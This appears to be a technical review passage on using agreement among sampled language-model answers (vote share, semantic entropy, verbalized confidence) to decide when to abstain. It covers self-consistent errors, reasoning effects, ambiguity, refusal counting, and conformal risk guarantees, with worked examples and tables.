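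Tan and colleagues also measured how well semantic entropy separates each kind of error from correct answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the AUROC was 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. The gap looks dramatic, but the way they selected the errors largely guarantees it. An error counts as self-consistent only if all its samples agree, so its entropy is 0 or close to it, and no correct answer can have a lower entropy. If all these errors have an entropy of 0, and so does a share $u$ of the correct answers, then

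$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac{1}{2}u+0\times(1-u)=\tfrac{u}{2}.$$

The best possible result is 0.5, and one would expect 0.46 if 92% of the correct answers were unanimous. (Some of the other reported results reach 0.54, which is possible if scoring used different samples from the 15 that defined the error.) Selection also raises the other figure, because every inconsistent error has some disagreement by definition. The frequency of self-consistent errors is therefore the more informative finding.

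Other kinds of detector also did worse on self-consistent errors, although selecting errors by their consistency affects these detectors less directly. For the same model and dataset, the average token log-probability had an AUROC of 0.82 on inconsistent errors and 0.63 on self-consistent ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.76 and 0.63. Even a classifier trained on the model's internal states fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Self-consistent errors therefore seem hard to detect from any information the same model can provide.

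Deciding when to abstain also depends on how often unanimous answers are wrong, which varies widely by model and dataset. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that when all the samples had the same meaning, Qwen3-8B was wrong on 25% of TriviaQA questions and 44% of questions from a Chinese counterpart of SimpleQA. For Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, the rates were 14% and 23%. The paper proposes scoring unanimous answers by their logits, which gave AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.67 on these questions. Someone with access only to the text can't use this method.

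If a system answers only when all samples agree, drawing more samples catches some wrong answers that the model gives almost every time. But the system then also withholds the same share of correct answers that the model gives just as often. And if the model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.999, 100 samples will still all agree on it about 90% of the time.

### High agreement on hard questions

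In Ding's study of samples drawn by course participants, the rank correlation between vote share and correctness was weakest, at 0.20, for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 was the largest of the three models and agreed with itself the most, but it was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. These are the error rates of the majority answers, with and without a cut-off of 0.8:

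| Model | Wrong, all entries | Entries with a vote share of at least 0.8 | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning written out first | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

An entry is one participant's result for one question, so the same question can count several times. With GPT-4.1, abstaining when agreement was below 0.8 would have reduced coverage by 23% and lowered selective risk only from 52% to 48%. The same rule was much more useful with GPT-4.1 mini, especially when the model wrote out its reasoning.

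The participants did not record which version of each model had answered, or when. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and 20 samples each. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed more than GPT-4.1 mini's, with an average vote share of 0.89 against 0.82, and both models got 48% of the questions right. This supports the finding that GPT-4.1's answers agreed more without being more accurate, but the rerun was too small to confirm that agreement predicted correctness less well for GPT-4.1. A few GPQA questions also appear ambiguous or mislabelled, so some of the confident errors may not be errors.

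Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two older and much smaller models on the same questions, with at least 64 samples per question at temperature 0.7:

| Vote share | Qwen2.5-7B: questions | Qwen2.5-7B: majority answer right | Llama-3-8B: questions | Llama-3-8B: majority answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
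| 0.75 to 1 | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

Abstaining when agreement was below 0.75 would have reduced Qwen's selective risk from 63% to 47%, at 30% coverage. It would have raised Llama's from 69% to 71%, at 18% coverage, but that rise could easily be chance because the top group had only 35 questions. Llama got 27% right with a single sample, barely better than random guessing, so it had little knowledge for its agreement to reflect.

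Bahuguna's main result is that voting lowers accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The harm is smaller than these figures suggest, since average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen. Voting hurts on nearly every question where the model's most likely answer is wrong. For example, if a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.3 and one wrong answer with probability 0.5, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but the majority of 64 samples is right only about 3% of the time. These two models' majority answers were wrong on about two-thirds of the questions. An earlier version of the paper attributed the weakness of agreement to confidence not tracking correctness on these problems, but Bahuguna has since withdrawn that explanation and now calls the cause unknown.

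Part of the weakness is unavoidable on multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess correctly. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, derives a limit by supposing that a model knows some answers and guesses at random on the rest. If its accuracy is $a$ and the chance of a lucky guess is $c$, it knows a share $K=(a-c)/(1-c)$ of the answers. No score can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the highest possible AUROC is

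$$\frac{K}{a}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}.$$

Google's Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of the four-option GPQA questions correctly. By this formula, more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and no score could have had an AUROC above 0.735. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605, which is weak, but it is only 0.13 below that limit, compared with 0.395 below a perfect 1.

High agreement on wrong answers does more harm in medicine. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, put 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models. A radiologist had marked wrong options as high-risk if acting on them could plausibly cause meaningful harm. The researchers calculated confidence from the entropy of repeated samples, scaled so that 100 meant every sample agreed. It averaged 94.9 for correct answers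 and 87.8 for high-risk errors. High-risk errors made up 12.0% of answers, and two-thirds of these errors scored at least 80, so a system that abstained below 80 would still have shown most of them.

In a further test with eight of the models, taking the majority answer, usually from 20 samples, lowered the rate of high-risk errors only from 9.4% to 9.1%. Adding a short explanation by a clinician to the prompt helped much more, lowering the rate across all 34 models from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinicians knew the correct answer when they wrote these explanations, so 2.6% is the best result that outside evidence could achieve. With automatically retrieved reference material, the rate was 9.6%.

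### Agreement on a position instead of an answer

Samples can also agree because the model favours one position in a list of options. A model that always picks the third option has a vote share of 1 on every multiple-choice question, even when that option is wrong.

Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions by drawing 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 in each of two random orders. The majority answer's accuracy fell from 50% in the original order to 29% in the shuffled orders for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. With only 48 questions, chance could account for much of these differences. But the majority answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of the questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever answer it contained, when 25% would be expected.

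When a model tends to pick the option in a certain position, drawing more samples from the same prompt repeats that preference. Shuffling the options before each sample, and counting votes by content instead of by letter, turns the preference into disagreement. A model that always picks the third option would then spread its votes across all four answers. Ding drew a separate set of samples for each order, so the experiment doesn't show how well a vote share over mixed orders would rank answers. Shuffling also doesn't help when a model favors a particular wrong answer for its content, because the model will pick that answer wherever it appears.

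### Do other models repeat the same errors?

When one model always makes the same mistake on a question, a different model may not make it. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. A system could therefore ask both models and abstain if they disagree.

Ding's results are less encouraging. He compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions, and looked at those that both models in a pair got wrong:

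| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Rate expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The expected rates allow for each model's preference for certain letters. The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the percentages have different denominators. Tan and colleagues divided by all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly. Ding left out questions that either model got right. If GPT-4.1 got about half of the 46 questions wrong, as it did in the main runs, Haiku gave the same wrong answer on roughly 10 out of 23, or 43%. That is still well above 9.6%, but a four-option question has only three wrong answers,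 while a short factual question can have hundreds. Tan and colleagues also counted an error as shared only if every sample from both models repeated it.

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. For each item, it compared the original answer with answers to three altered versions, for example with new wording, reordered options or a translation, rather than resampling the same prompt. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8. A system that abstained below 0.8 would have answered 89.7% of the items and reduced its error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Agreement was clearly informative, since about a third of the answers below the cut-off were wrong, but most of the errors were above it.

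Zhang and colleagues also found that both models were consistently wrong on the same items 3.5 times as often as they would have been if they failed independently. Some excess is expected because questions differ in difficulty, and models with nothing else in common can still fail on the same hard questions. The reason makes little difference to a system that relies on a second model. Wind and colleagues found shared errors in a majority vote among Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Without outside evidence, the majority was wrong on 14.5% of the radiology questions, and in almost half of those cases all three models had chosen the same wrong option.

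A second model seems most worthwhile for short factual questions, which have many possible wrong answers. It is a weaker safeguard for hard multiple-choice questions.

Tan and colleagues tested another way to use a second model. They gave it the first model's answer and trained a classifier on its internal states to predict whether the answer was correct. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, a classifier that used the internal states of Llama 3.1 70B had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.825 for one that used Qwen's own. The first model can be a black box, because the second needs only the text of the first model's answer. But developers must run the second model themselves, and they need labelled examples to train the classifier.

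### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Comparing reasoning models with other models doesn't show how reasoning affects agreement, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with or without reasoning from the same weights. He sampled eight answers per question at temperature 0.6 on five sets of questions.

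His main measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If a problem has $n$ wrong samples, of which $n_a$ give the wrong answer $a$, this probability is

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For example, if five samples are wrong and split between 12 (three times) and 15 (twice), then $C=(3\times2+2\times1)/(5\times4)=0.4$. It was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons:

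| Questions | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition maths) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond, four options | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro, ten options | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Many of these differences are imprecise on their own, so the evidence is that they all have the same sign. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so the two columns for each model cover different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that produced at least two wrong samples in both modes. The probability was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. A preference for certain answer positions can't explain the difference on the multiple-choice questions,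 because the weights and prompts were the same in both modes.

Reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which a wrong answer could win the vote. The share of problems with fewer than half of their samples correct fell from an average of 36.9% with reasoning off to 13.6% with it on.

These two effects partly offset each other in a system that abstains. With reasoning on, a wrong answer is more likely to pass the cut-off, but there are fewer wrong answers. Suppose that with reasoning off, the majority answer is wrong on 37 of 100 questions and 30% of those wrong answers pass the cut-off, while with reasoning on, it is wrong on 14 and 50% of those pass. The system would show about 11 wrong answers with reasoning off and 7 with it on. Reasoning would make the system safer overall, even though abstaining would catch only 50% of the errors instead of 70%.

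Agreement also ranked answers slightly less well with reasoning on. For the 8B model, its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 across the other four sets. The 32B model showed similar falls. But AUROC did not fall on every set of questions, and Althoubi found no such disadvantage when he compared reasoning models with different non-reasoning ones. Developers who turn on reasoning should measure selective risk again instead of assuming that a given vote share carries the same risk as before.

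Bahuguna could not find why agreement failed, and Althoubi suggests that the cause is the concentration of errors. This may partly explain why agreement fails for reasoning models, but Bahuguna's two models have no reasoning mode, so it can't be why agreement failed for them.

### Disagreement without ignorance

Samples can also disagree when the model has all the information it needs, as with Cole and colleagues' question about "the new fallout game". *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) calls this aleatoric uncertainty because it comes from the question, unlike epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge.

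Vote share and entropy combine uncertainty from gaps in the model's knowledge with uncertainty from the question itself. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that consistency-based scores are guaranteed to track knowledge gaps only when the question adds no uncertainty of its own. In the accompanying experiments, these scores performed close to chance on ambiguous questions.

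But samples can agree even when a question is ambiguous. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that questions with several right answers made models look more uncertain, as expected, but that underspecified questions often made them look less uncertain. The models settled on one interpretation and answered it consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for wrong answers. If every sample assumes the same Fallout game, the vote share is 1 even though the user may have meant another. For some models, verbalized confidence was better at identifying underspecified questions.

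One remedy is to write out several specific versions of the question and sample answers to each. If all versions are equally likely, the entropy of the pooled answers splits into two parts:

$$H_{\text{total}}=H_{\text{within}}+H_{\text{between}}.$$

$H_{\text{within}}$ is the average entropy of the answers to a single version, and $H_{\text{between}}$ is the part that comes from not knowing which version the user meant. Here are three invented results for a question with two possible meanings:

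| Answers to version 1 | Answers to version 2 | Total | Within | Between | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All "Boston" | All "Denver" | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | Ask which one the user means |
| Half "Boston", half "Denver" | Half "Boston", half "Denver" | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | Abstain |
| All "Boston" | All "Boston" | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answer |

The first two rows have the same pooled answers, so taking more samples from the original question could not distinguish them. A clarifying question would help in the first case, but in the second the model would still be guessing after the user replied.

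*From Answers to Interpretations* argues that answers can be an unnecessary or misleading guide to ambiguity, and estimates ambiguity directly from the possible interpretations of the question. The answers in the third row are misleading because they do not vary even though the question is ambiguous. This objection matters less for abstaining than for detecting ambiguity, since a correct answer that fits every interpretation is safe to show. Ambiguity also remains difficult to detect, as the method based on interpretations improved on the alternative but had an average AUROC of only 0.63.

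Sampling answers to every version also takes a lot of computation, since five versions with five samples each require 25 answers, plus the work of writing the versions. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), which is about medical questions, describes such methods as too slow for answering in real time. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* instead estimates how ambiguous the question is and adjusts the uncertainty score accordingly. A system could then accept more disagreement on a question it had identified as open-ended, though an error in the ambiguity estimate would affect the decision to abstain.

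### Testing whether varied answers are guesses

Some questions, such as "Name a continent on Earth", are clear but have several right answers. A system that abstains when sampled answers disagree could withhold a correct answer to such a question.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) proposed a test for such cases in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*. They add the model's earlier answers to the prompt and repeat the question. If the model has learned several right answers, adding one of them to the prompt should hardly change its next answer. If it hasn't learned a right answer, it is more likely to copy the one in the prompt.

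The mutual information between the answers measures this dependence. For two answers, it is

$$I=\sum_{a,b}p(a)\,p(b\mid a)\ln\frac{p(b\mid a)}{p(b)},$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability that the first answer is $a$, $p(b\mid a)$ is the probability that the model answers $b$ after seeing $a$, and $p(b)$ is the overall probability that the second answer is $b$. Suppose a model names Asia or Africa with equal probability, and still does so after seeing either one. The mutual information is 0. Now suppose it is torn between two birthdays, but after seeing one of them repeats it 90% of the time. The mutual information is 0.37 nats. The first answers have the same entropy in both cases, 0.69 nats, but only the second model seems to be guessing.

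The test depends on the model's tendency to copy text from its prompt, which may have little to do with what it knows. A model might also take the repeated question as a request for a different answer, and avoiding the earlier answer raises the mutual information just as copying it does. Without access to probabilities, a user would have to estimate them by sampling again after each distinct first answer. Four first answers with ten follow-ups each would require 40 more samples.

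The test can't detect self-consistent errors either. If the model always gives the same first answer, the second answer can't vary with it, so the mutual information is 0 whether the answer is right or wrong.

A simpler approach is to check one candidate answer at a time. A system could ask the model ten times whether Asia is a continent and use the share of "yes" replies as its confidence, so other correct answers no longer lower Asia's score. But a model that has learned a wrong answer may well confirm it every time, and it could reply "yes" when asked about a guessed birthday merely because the date is plausible.

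### How should refusals count?

Some samples may contain no answer. If a model gives the year 1912 in four of ten samples and says it doesn't know in the other six, the measured agreement depends on how the system counts refusals.

Researchers handle refusals in different ways. Tan and colleagues removed them before testing their detectors, whereas Farquhar and colleagues treated a majority of refusals as a sign of maximum uncertainty. Researchers also differ on answers that the software cannot read, which Ding counts as wrong and Bahuguna drops before the vote.

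Here is what three possible rules do with ten samples. Each cell gives the vote share of "1912", followed by the entropy in nats:

| Rule | Eight "1912", two refusals | Four "1912", six refusals | Ten refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop refusals | 1.0; 0 | 1.0; 0 | No score |
| Put all refusals in one cluster | 0.8; 0.50 | 0.4; 0.67 | 0; 0 |
| Give each refusal its own cluster | 0.8; 0.64 | 0.4; 1.75 | 0; 2.30 |

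Dropping refusals is reasonable in research on telling right answers from wrong ones, but risky in a system that has to decide whether to answer, because it makes "1912" look unanimous even when most samples declined to give a year. Putting all refusals in one cluster gives a sensible vote share but a misleadingly low entropy when all ten samples are refusals. Giving each refusal its own cluster avoids both problems. As with unreadable samples, the cautious choice is to keep refusals in the total when computing the vote share. A system should never treat a refusal as the leading answer.

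More samples give a better estimate of how often the model refuses, but they don't show why. A model may refuse because it lacks the information or because a safety rule applies. Refusals caused by a safety rule are not evidence against an answer such as "1912". If the wording of the refusals shows that a safety rule applies, the system should follow that rule rather than use confidence to decide whether to answer.

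The system also has to recognise refusals correctly. Tan and colleagues' grading instructions put "I don't know" in the same category as a request for more context about which Obama the user means. An abstaining system should distinguish the two, because it can pass the request for context on to the user. The same instructions accept a reply that names Obama's daughters correctly but adds that the model is not sure. A rule that searches for phrases like "not sure" would count that reply as a refusal and lower the correct answer's vote share.

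## What does abstaining on disagreement gain, and at what cost?

A system that abstains gives fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, and the agreement cut-off determines how many of each it loses. To choose a cut-off, developers need questions that have known answers and resemble those the system will receive. They run the system on these questions with the same model, number of samples, temperature and equivalence judge as in real use, then count the errors at each level of agreement.

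Here is an invented result for 200 questions with ten samples each:

| Vote share | Questions | Wrong | Error rate at this level | Coverage with the cut-off here | Selective risk with the cut-off here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90 | 6 | 6.7% | 45% | 6.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 40 | 8 | 20% | 65% | 10.8% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 40 | 18 | 45% | 85% | 18.8% |
| Below 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 100% | 28% |

A system that always answers makes 56 errors. An agreement cut-off of 0.5 prevents 24 of them but loses six correct answers. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 prevents another 18 errors but loses 22 more correct answers. Requiring unanimity prevents eight more errors but loses 32 more correct answers, or four for every error prevented.

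The best cut-off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a wrong answer does $k$ times as much harm as a correct one does good, and abstaining does neither. Showing the answers at a given level of agreement is worthwhile if their error rate is below $1/(1+k)$. With $k=1$ the limit is 50%, so the system should use a cut-off of 0.5. With $k=3$ it should use 0.8, and with $k=9$ it should require unanimity. With $k=20$ it should not answer at all. The limit applies to the error rate at each level, not to the selective risk, because unanimous answers can bring that average below the limit even when the error rate at a lower level of agreement is above it.

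Even with a perfect confidence score, a system might have to abstain on some questions. If a share $\mu$ of all answers is wrong and the selective risk must not exceed $\alpha$, the system has to abstain on at least $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ of the questions. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) cites this bound. For the invented questions and a limit of 10%, the system has to abstain on at least 20%. Vote share is far from perfect here, since abstaining on 35% of the questions still leaves a selective risk of 10.8%.

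### How far can 200 questions be trusted?

Six errors in 90 unanimous answers do not show that the true risk is below 10%, because a rule with a true risk of exactly 10% would make six or fewer errors about 19% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the risk is about 13%. To support a claim of less than 10% at that confidence level, the system could make at most four errors in 90 answers. If the error rate stayed at 6.7%, the developers would need about 240 unanimous answers, which would take about 530 labelled questions.

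Trying several cut-offs makes this worse, because the one that looks best may just have been lucky. Developers can choose the cut-off on one set of questions and measure its risk on another. Alternatively, they can apply a stricter test to each candidate, as Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) do in *Unanimously Wrong*, using a procedure called Learn-then-Test. For a cut-off at which the system shows $n_c$ answers and gets $E_c$ wrong, they calculate the chance of so few errors if the true selective risk were exactly the limit $\alpha$:

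$$p_c=\Pr[\text{Bin}(n_c,\alpha)\le E_c].$$

Each of the four candidate cut-offs passes only if its $p_c$ is at most $0.05/4=0.0125$, which keeps the overall chance of a false assurance to 5%. The system then uses the passing cut-off with the highest coverage. For the invented questions, even requiring unanimity narrowly fails at a limit of 15%, with $p_c=0.0131$, but the cut-off of 0.8 passes easily at a limit of 20%. So the developers could guarantee only a selective risk of at most 20% for a rule whose observed selective risk was 10.8%. More labelled questions would narrow this gap.

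### What conformal abstention guarantees

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, offer a different guarantee. In their experiments, the system takes the model's greedy answer and draws ten more samples at temperature 0.9. It then asks the model to rate how similar each sample is to the greedy answer, given the question. The score is the number of samples rated similar enough, and the system abstains if the score is below $\lambda$. Using $n$ labelled questions, they choose the lowest $\lambda$ for which

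$$\frac{n}{n+1}L_n(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

Here $L_n(\lambda)$ is the number of wrong answers the system shows divided by $n$, the total number of questions, including those on which it abstains. The left-hand side is therefore the number of wrong answers shown plus one, divided by $n + 1$, as if the system had answered one more question incorrectly.

The method guarantees that the chance of a wrong answer to a new question is at most $\alpha$, counting no abstention as an error. It does not limit selective risk, so a system that answered 20% of questions and got half of those wrong would satisfy a limit of 10%. For the invented questions, the figure compared with $\alpha$ is $15/201$, or 7.5%, at a cut-off of 0.8 and $33/201$, or 16.4%, at a cut-off of 0.5. Given a limit of 10% and the four cut-offs in the table, the method would pick 0.8, although 10.8% of the answers given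 at that cut-off were wrong.

The same method cannot limit selective risk directly, because its proof requires that the risk never rises when the cut-off does. Raising the cut-off never increases the number of wrong answers shown, but it can increase their share if it removes mostly correct ones. Learn-then-Test does not require this condition. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes another method, COIN, that controls the error rate among accepted answers with upper confidence bounds.

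The conformal guarantee holds on average over new questions and possible sets of labelled questions. An unlucky set can produce a cut-off with a risk above the limit, so Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also test versions that hold with high probability over the choice of set. Neither kind of guarantee covers each topic separately. If half the questions are about geography and half about medicine, a system could answer 2% of the geography questions and 18% of the medicine questions wrongly and still meet a limit of 10%. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* similarly notes that the guarantee for conformal methods that remove doubtful claims from a text does not make any particular answer certain.

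All of this assumes that the labelled questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A random sample of past users' questions meets this condition if future users ask similar ones. The condition fails if the topics change, the provider updates the model, or the labelled questions are easier than the real ones. Wang, Wang and Yang sampled eight answers to each medical question and found that unanimous votes were wrong 13.4% of the time on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 79.0% of the time on a harder, expert-level set. A system that required unanimity because of the MedQA result would be wrong on most of the questions it answered in the harder set, and it could not raise its cut-off because unanimity is already the maximum. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its cut-offs on separate labelled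 questions but claims no conformal guarantee, because exchangeability may fail.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested their method with Google's Gemini Pro, a model from 2023. One dataset asked when a person could have gone somewhere, given a list of sightings during the day, and the model often gave long answers. With 3,200 labelled questions and an error limit of 10%, the system abstained on 11.2% of test questions and answered 6.5% wrongly, a selective risk of about 7.3%. Without the conformal correction, the results were almost the same, with 10.7% abstentions and 6.8% wrong answers. The choice of score mattered more: an uncorrected rule that used the log-probability of the answer instead of agreement abstained on 22.8% and still answered 8.2% wrongly. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores performed about equally well.

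The guarantee also depends on correct labels. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* tests systems that turn questions into database queries. The researchers drew 50 queries per question, grouped those that returned the same result, and set a conformal cut-off to limit the rate of wrong answers to 10%. They labelled the queries by running them on a single database, where a wrong query can return the right table by chance. When two experts judged the queries instead, the rate of wrong answers was 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for another.

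The same database also determined which queries counted as equivalent. In all 16 comparisons, an agreement score looked better when the database used to group the queries also graded them. Developers who use one language model both to judge equivalence and to grade answers may have the same problem, because a mistake about which answers match could affect both the agreement score and the grades.

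### A trial on radiology images

In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on questions about medical images. They used 500 questions from the public VQA-Med 2019 test set and 206 clinical cases with confirmed diagnoses. For each question, they sampled 15 answers from GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 at temperature 1 and asked the same model which answers meant the same thing. They graded a separate answer, generated at temperature 0.1.

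They computed entropy with base-10 logarithms, so 15 different answers give a maximum of 1.18. Their cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.3 (1.38 and 0.69 nats) are about half and a quarter of that maximum.

| Model | Accuracy on all 706 questions | Questions kept at 0.6 | Accuracy at 0.6 | Questions kept at 0.3 | Accuracy at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 499 (70.7%) | 65.9% | 334 (47.3%) | 76.3% |
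| GPT-4.1 | 54.8% | 626 (88.7%) | 60.4% | 499 (70.7%) | 68.3% |

(The published table gives 62.9% instead of 65.9% and 63.8% instead of 68.3%. Those two figures contradict the improvements printed beside them and the results for the separate datasets, which both support the higher values.)

The stricter cut-off raised GPT-4o's accuracy by almost 25 percentage points, but nearly a quarter of the answers shown were still wrong. It withheld 262 of the 341 wrong answers, along with 110 correct ones. For GPT-4.1, almost a third of the answers shown were wrong.

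These cut-offs are more lenient than they may seem. A 4–4–4–3 split among four answers has an entropy just under 0.6, so the system would answer at the looser cut-off even though no answer has more than 27% of the samples. At the stricter cut-off of 0.3, it would still answer when the samples split 9–6 between two answers.

The same cut-off also affects the two models differently. A cut-off of 0.6 for GPT-4o kept the same number of questions as a cut-off of 0.3 for GPT-4.1, with fairly similar accuracy. Wienholt and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off separately for each model and clinical use, on labelled questions set aside for the purpose.

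Much of the improvement came from avoiding one type of question. A quarter of the VQA-Med questions asked what was abnormal in the image, and both models got fewer than 14% of these right. The other questions asked about the imaging method, the plane or the organ, and were much easier. At 0.3, GPT-4o answered only 11 of the 125 abnormality questions, and its overall accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 59.0% to 79.0%. If its accuracy on each type of question had stayed the same, the change in the mix of questions would still have raised its overall accuracy to 72.6%. By the same calculation, the change in mix accounts for about 11 of GPT-4.1's 13 points of improvement.

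A simple rule could therefore compete with entropy on this dataset. If GPT-4.1 had refused only the abnormality questions, it would have answered 375 questions with 80.0% accuracy. With the entropy cut-off of 0.3, it answered 373 with 76.1% accuracy. GPT-4o was more accurate with the same cut-off than the 74.1% it would have reached with the simple rule, but it answered fewer questions. Developers should check their labelled questions for such patterns before drawing 15 samples per question.

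Entropy helped little within the abnormality questions because the models had little relevant knowledge. At a threshold of 0.3, GPT-4.1 answered 31 of them and got only three right, which was no more accurate than answering them all. A doctor would probably most want help with these questions.

### Asking the model how confident it is

Verbalized confidence is much cheaper than agreement because it needs only one sample. Del and colleagues compared the two on their 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice, with the reasoning models gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. They also tested a combined score, which is the average of the vote share and the mean confidence stated by the samples that gave the majority answer. These are the mean AUROCs:

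| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science and technology | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Verbalized confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Vote share | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Vote share | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Vote share | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

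On the science and technology tasks, the stated confidence from one sample ranked answers about as well as the votes of five samples. In all three groups of tasks, two samples with both signals did better than eight samples with either signal alone. With both signals, going from two samples to eight added 0.042 in mathematics and about 0.02 in the other two groups.

The combination works well with two samples partly because vote share is so coarse. It is 1 if the samples agree and 0.5 if they don't, so most questions tie, and stated confidence breaks the ties. Suppose two samples both answer 1912, with stated confidences of 90% and 80%. The combined score is $(1+0.85)/2$, or about 0.93. If they disagree, the score is at most 0.75, whatever the stated confidence. A question with disagreement can rank above one with agreement only if its stated confidence is more than 50 points higher. The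 exact weights made little difference in the experiments, as long as both signals counted.

There were some exceptions to the averages. On the small set of AIME problems, two votes had an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.664 for one stated confidence. Vote share was also better on law questions, where neither signal was strong. The mean AUROC of stated confidence in mathematics ranged from 0.676 to 0.738 across six ways of asking for it. Three of these had the model reread its full reasoning before judging it, but Del and colleagues found that this helped much less than drawing a second sample.

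Hobelsberger and colleagues got the opposite ranking of the two signals with Llama 3.2 3B, which does not reason at length. They measured agreement as the average similarity in meaning between pairs of samples. On the two datasets where they report this score, the AUROCs were:

| Score | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence, one sample | 0.573 | 0.700 |
| Verbalized confidence weighted by agreement, five samples | 0.746 | 0.690 |
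| Similarity among five samples | 0.758 | 0.793 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.836 | 0.841 |
| CoCoA | 0.844 | 0.841 |

On SQuAD, the model's stated confidence averaged 97.6%, while its accuracy was 86.8%. Confidence that is nearly always close to 100% cannot rank answers well, so agreement was the more informative signal for this model. The reasoning models in Del and colleagues' study may judge their own answers better, but the tasks and measures of agreement also differed, so the cause is unclear from these two studies.

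The two best scores in the table need token probabilities, which a black-box model does not provide. CoCoA measures uncertainty by multiplying the answer's negative log-probability by its average dissimilarity to ten other samples. Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled this to a confidence between 0 and 1 and accepted only answers above 0.8. This raised accuracy from 60.8% to 87.1% on TriviaQA, at 52.8% coverage, and from 68.0% to 89.2% on GSM8K, at 38.8% coverage. The answer's probability alone did about as well as CoCoA on TriviaQA and better on GSM8K (0.838 against 0.786), so agreement adds little to the ranking on these datasets when the probability is available.

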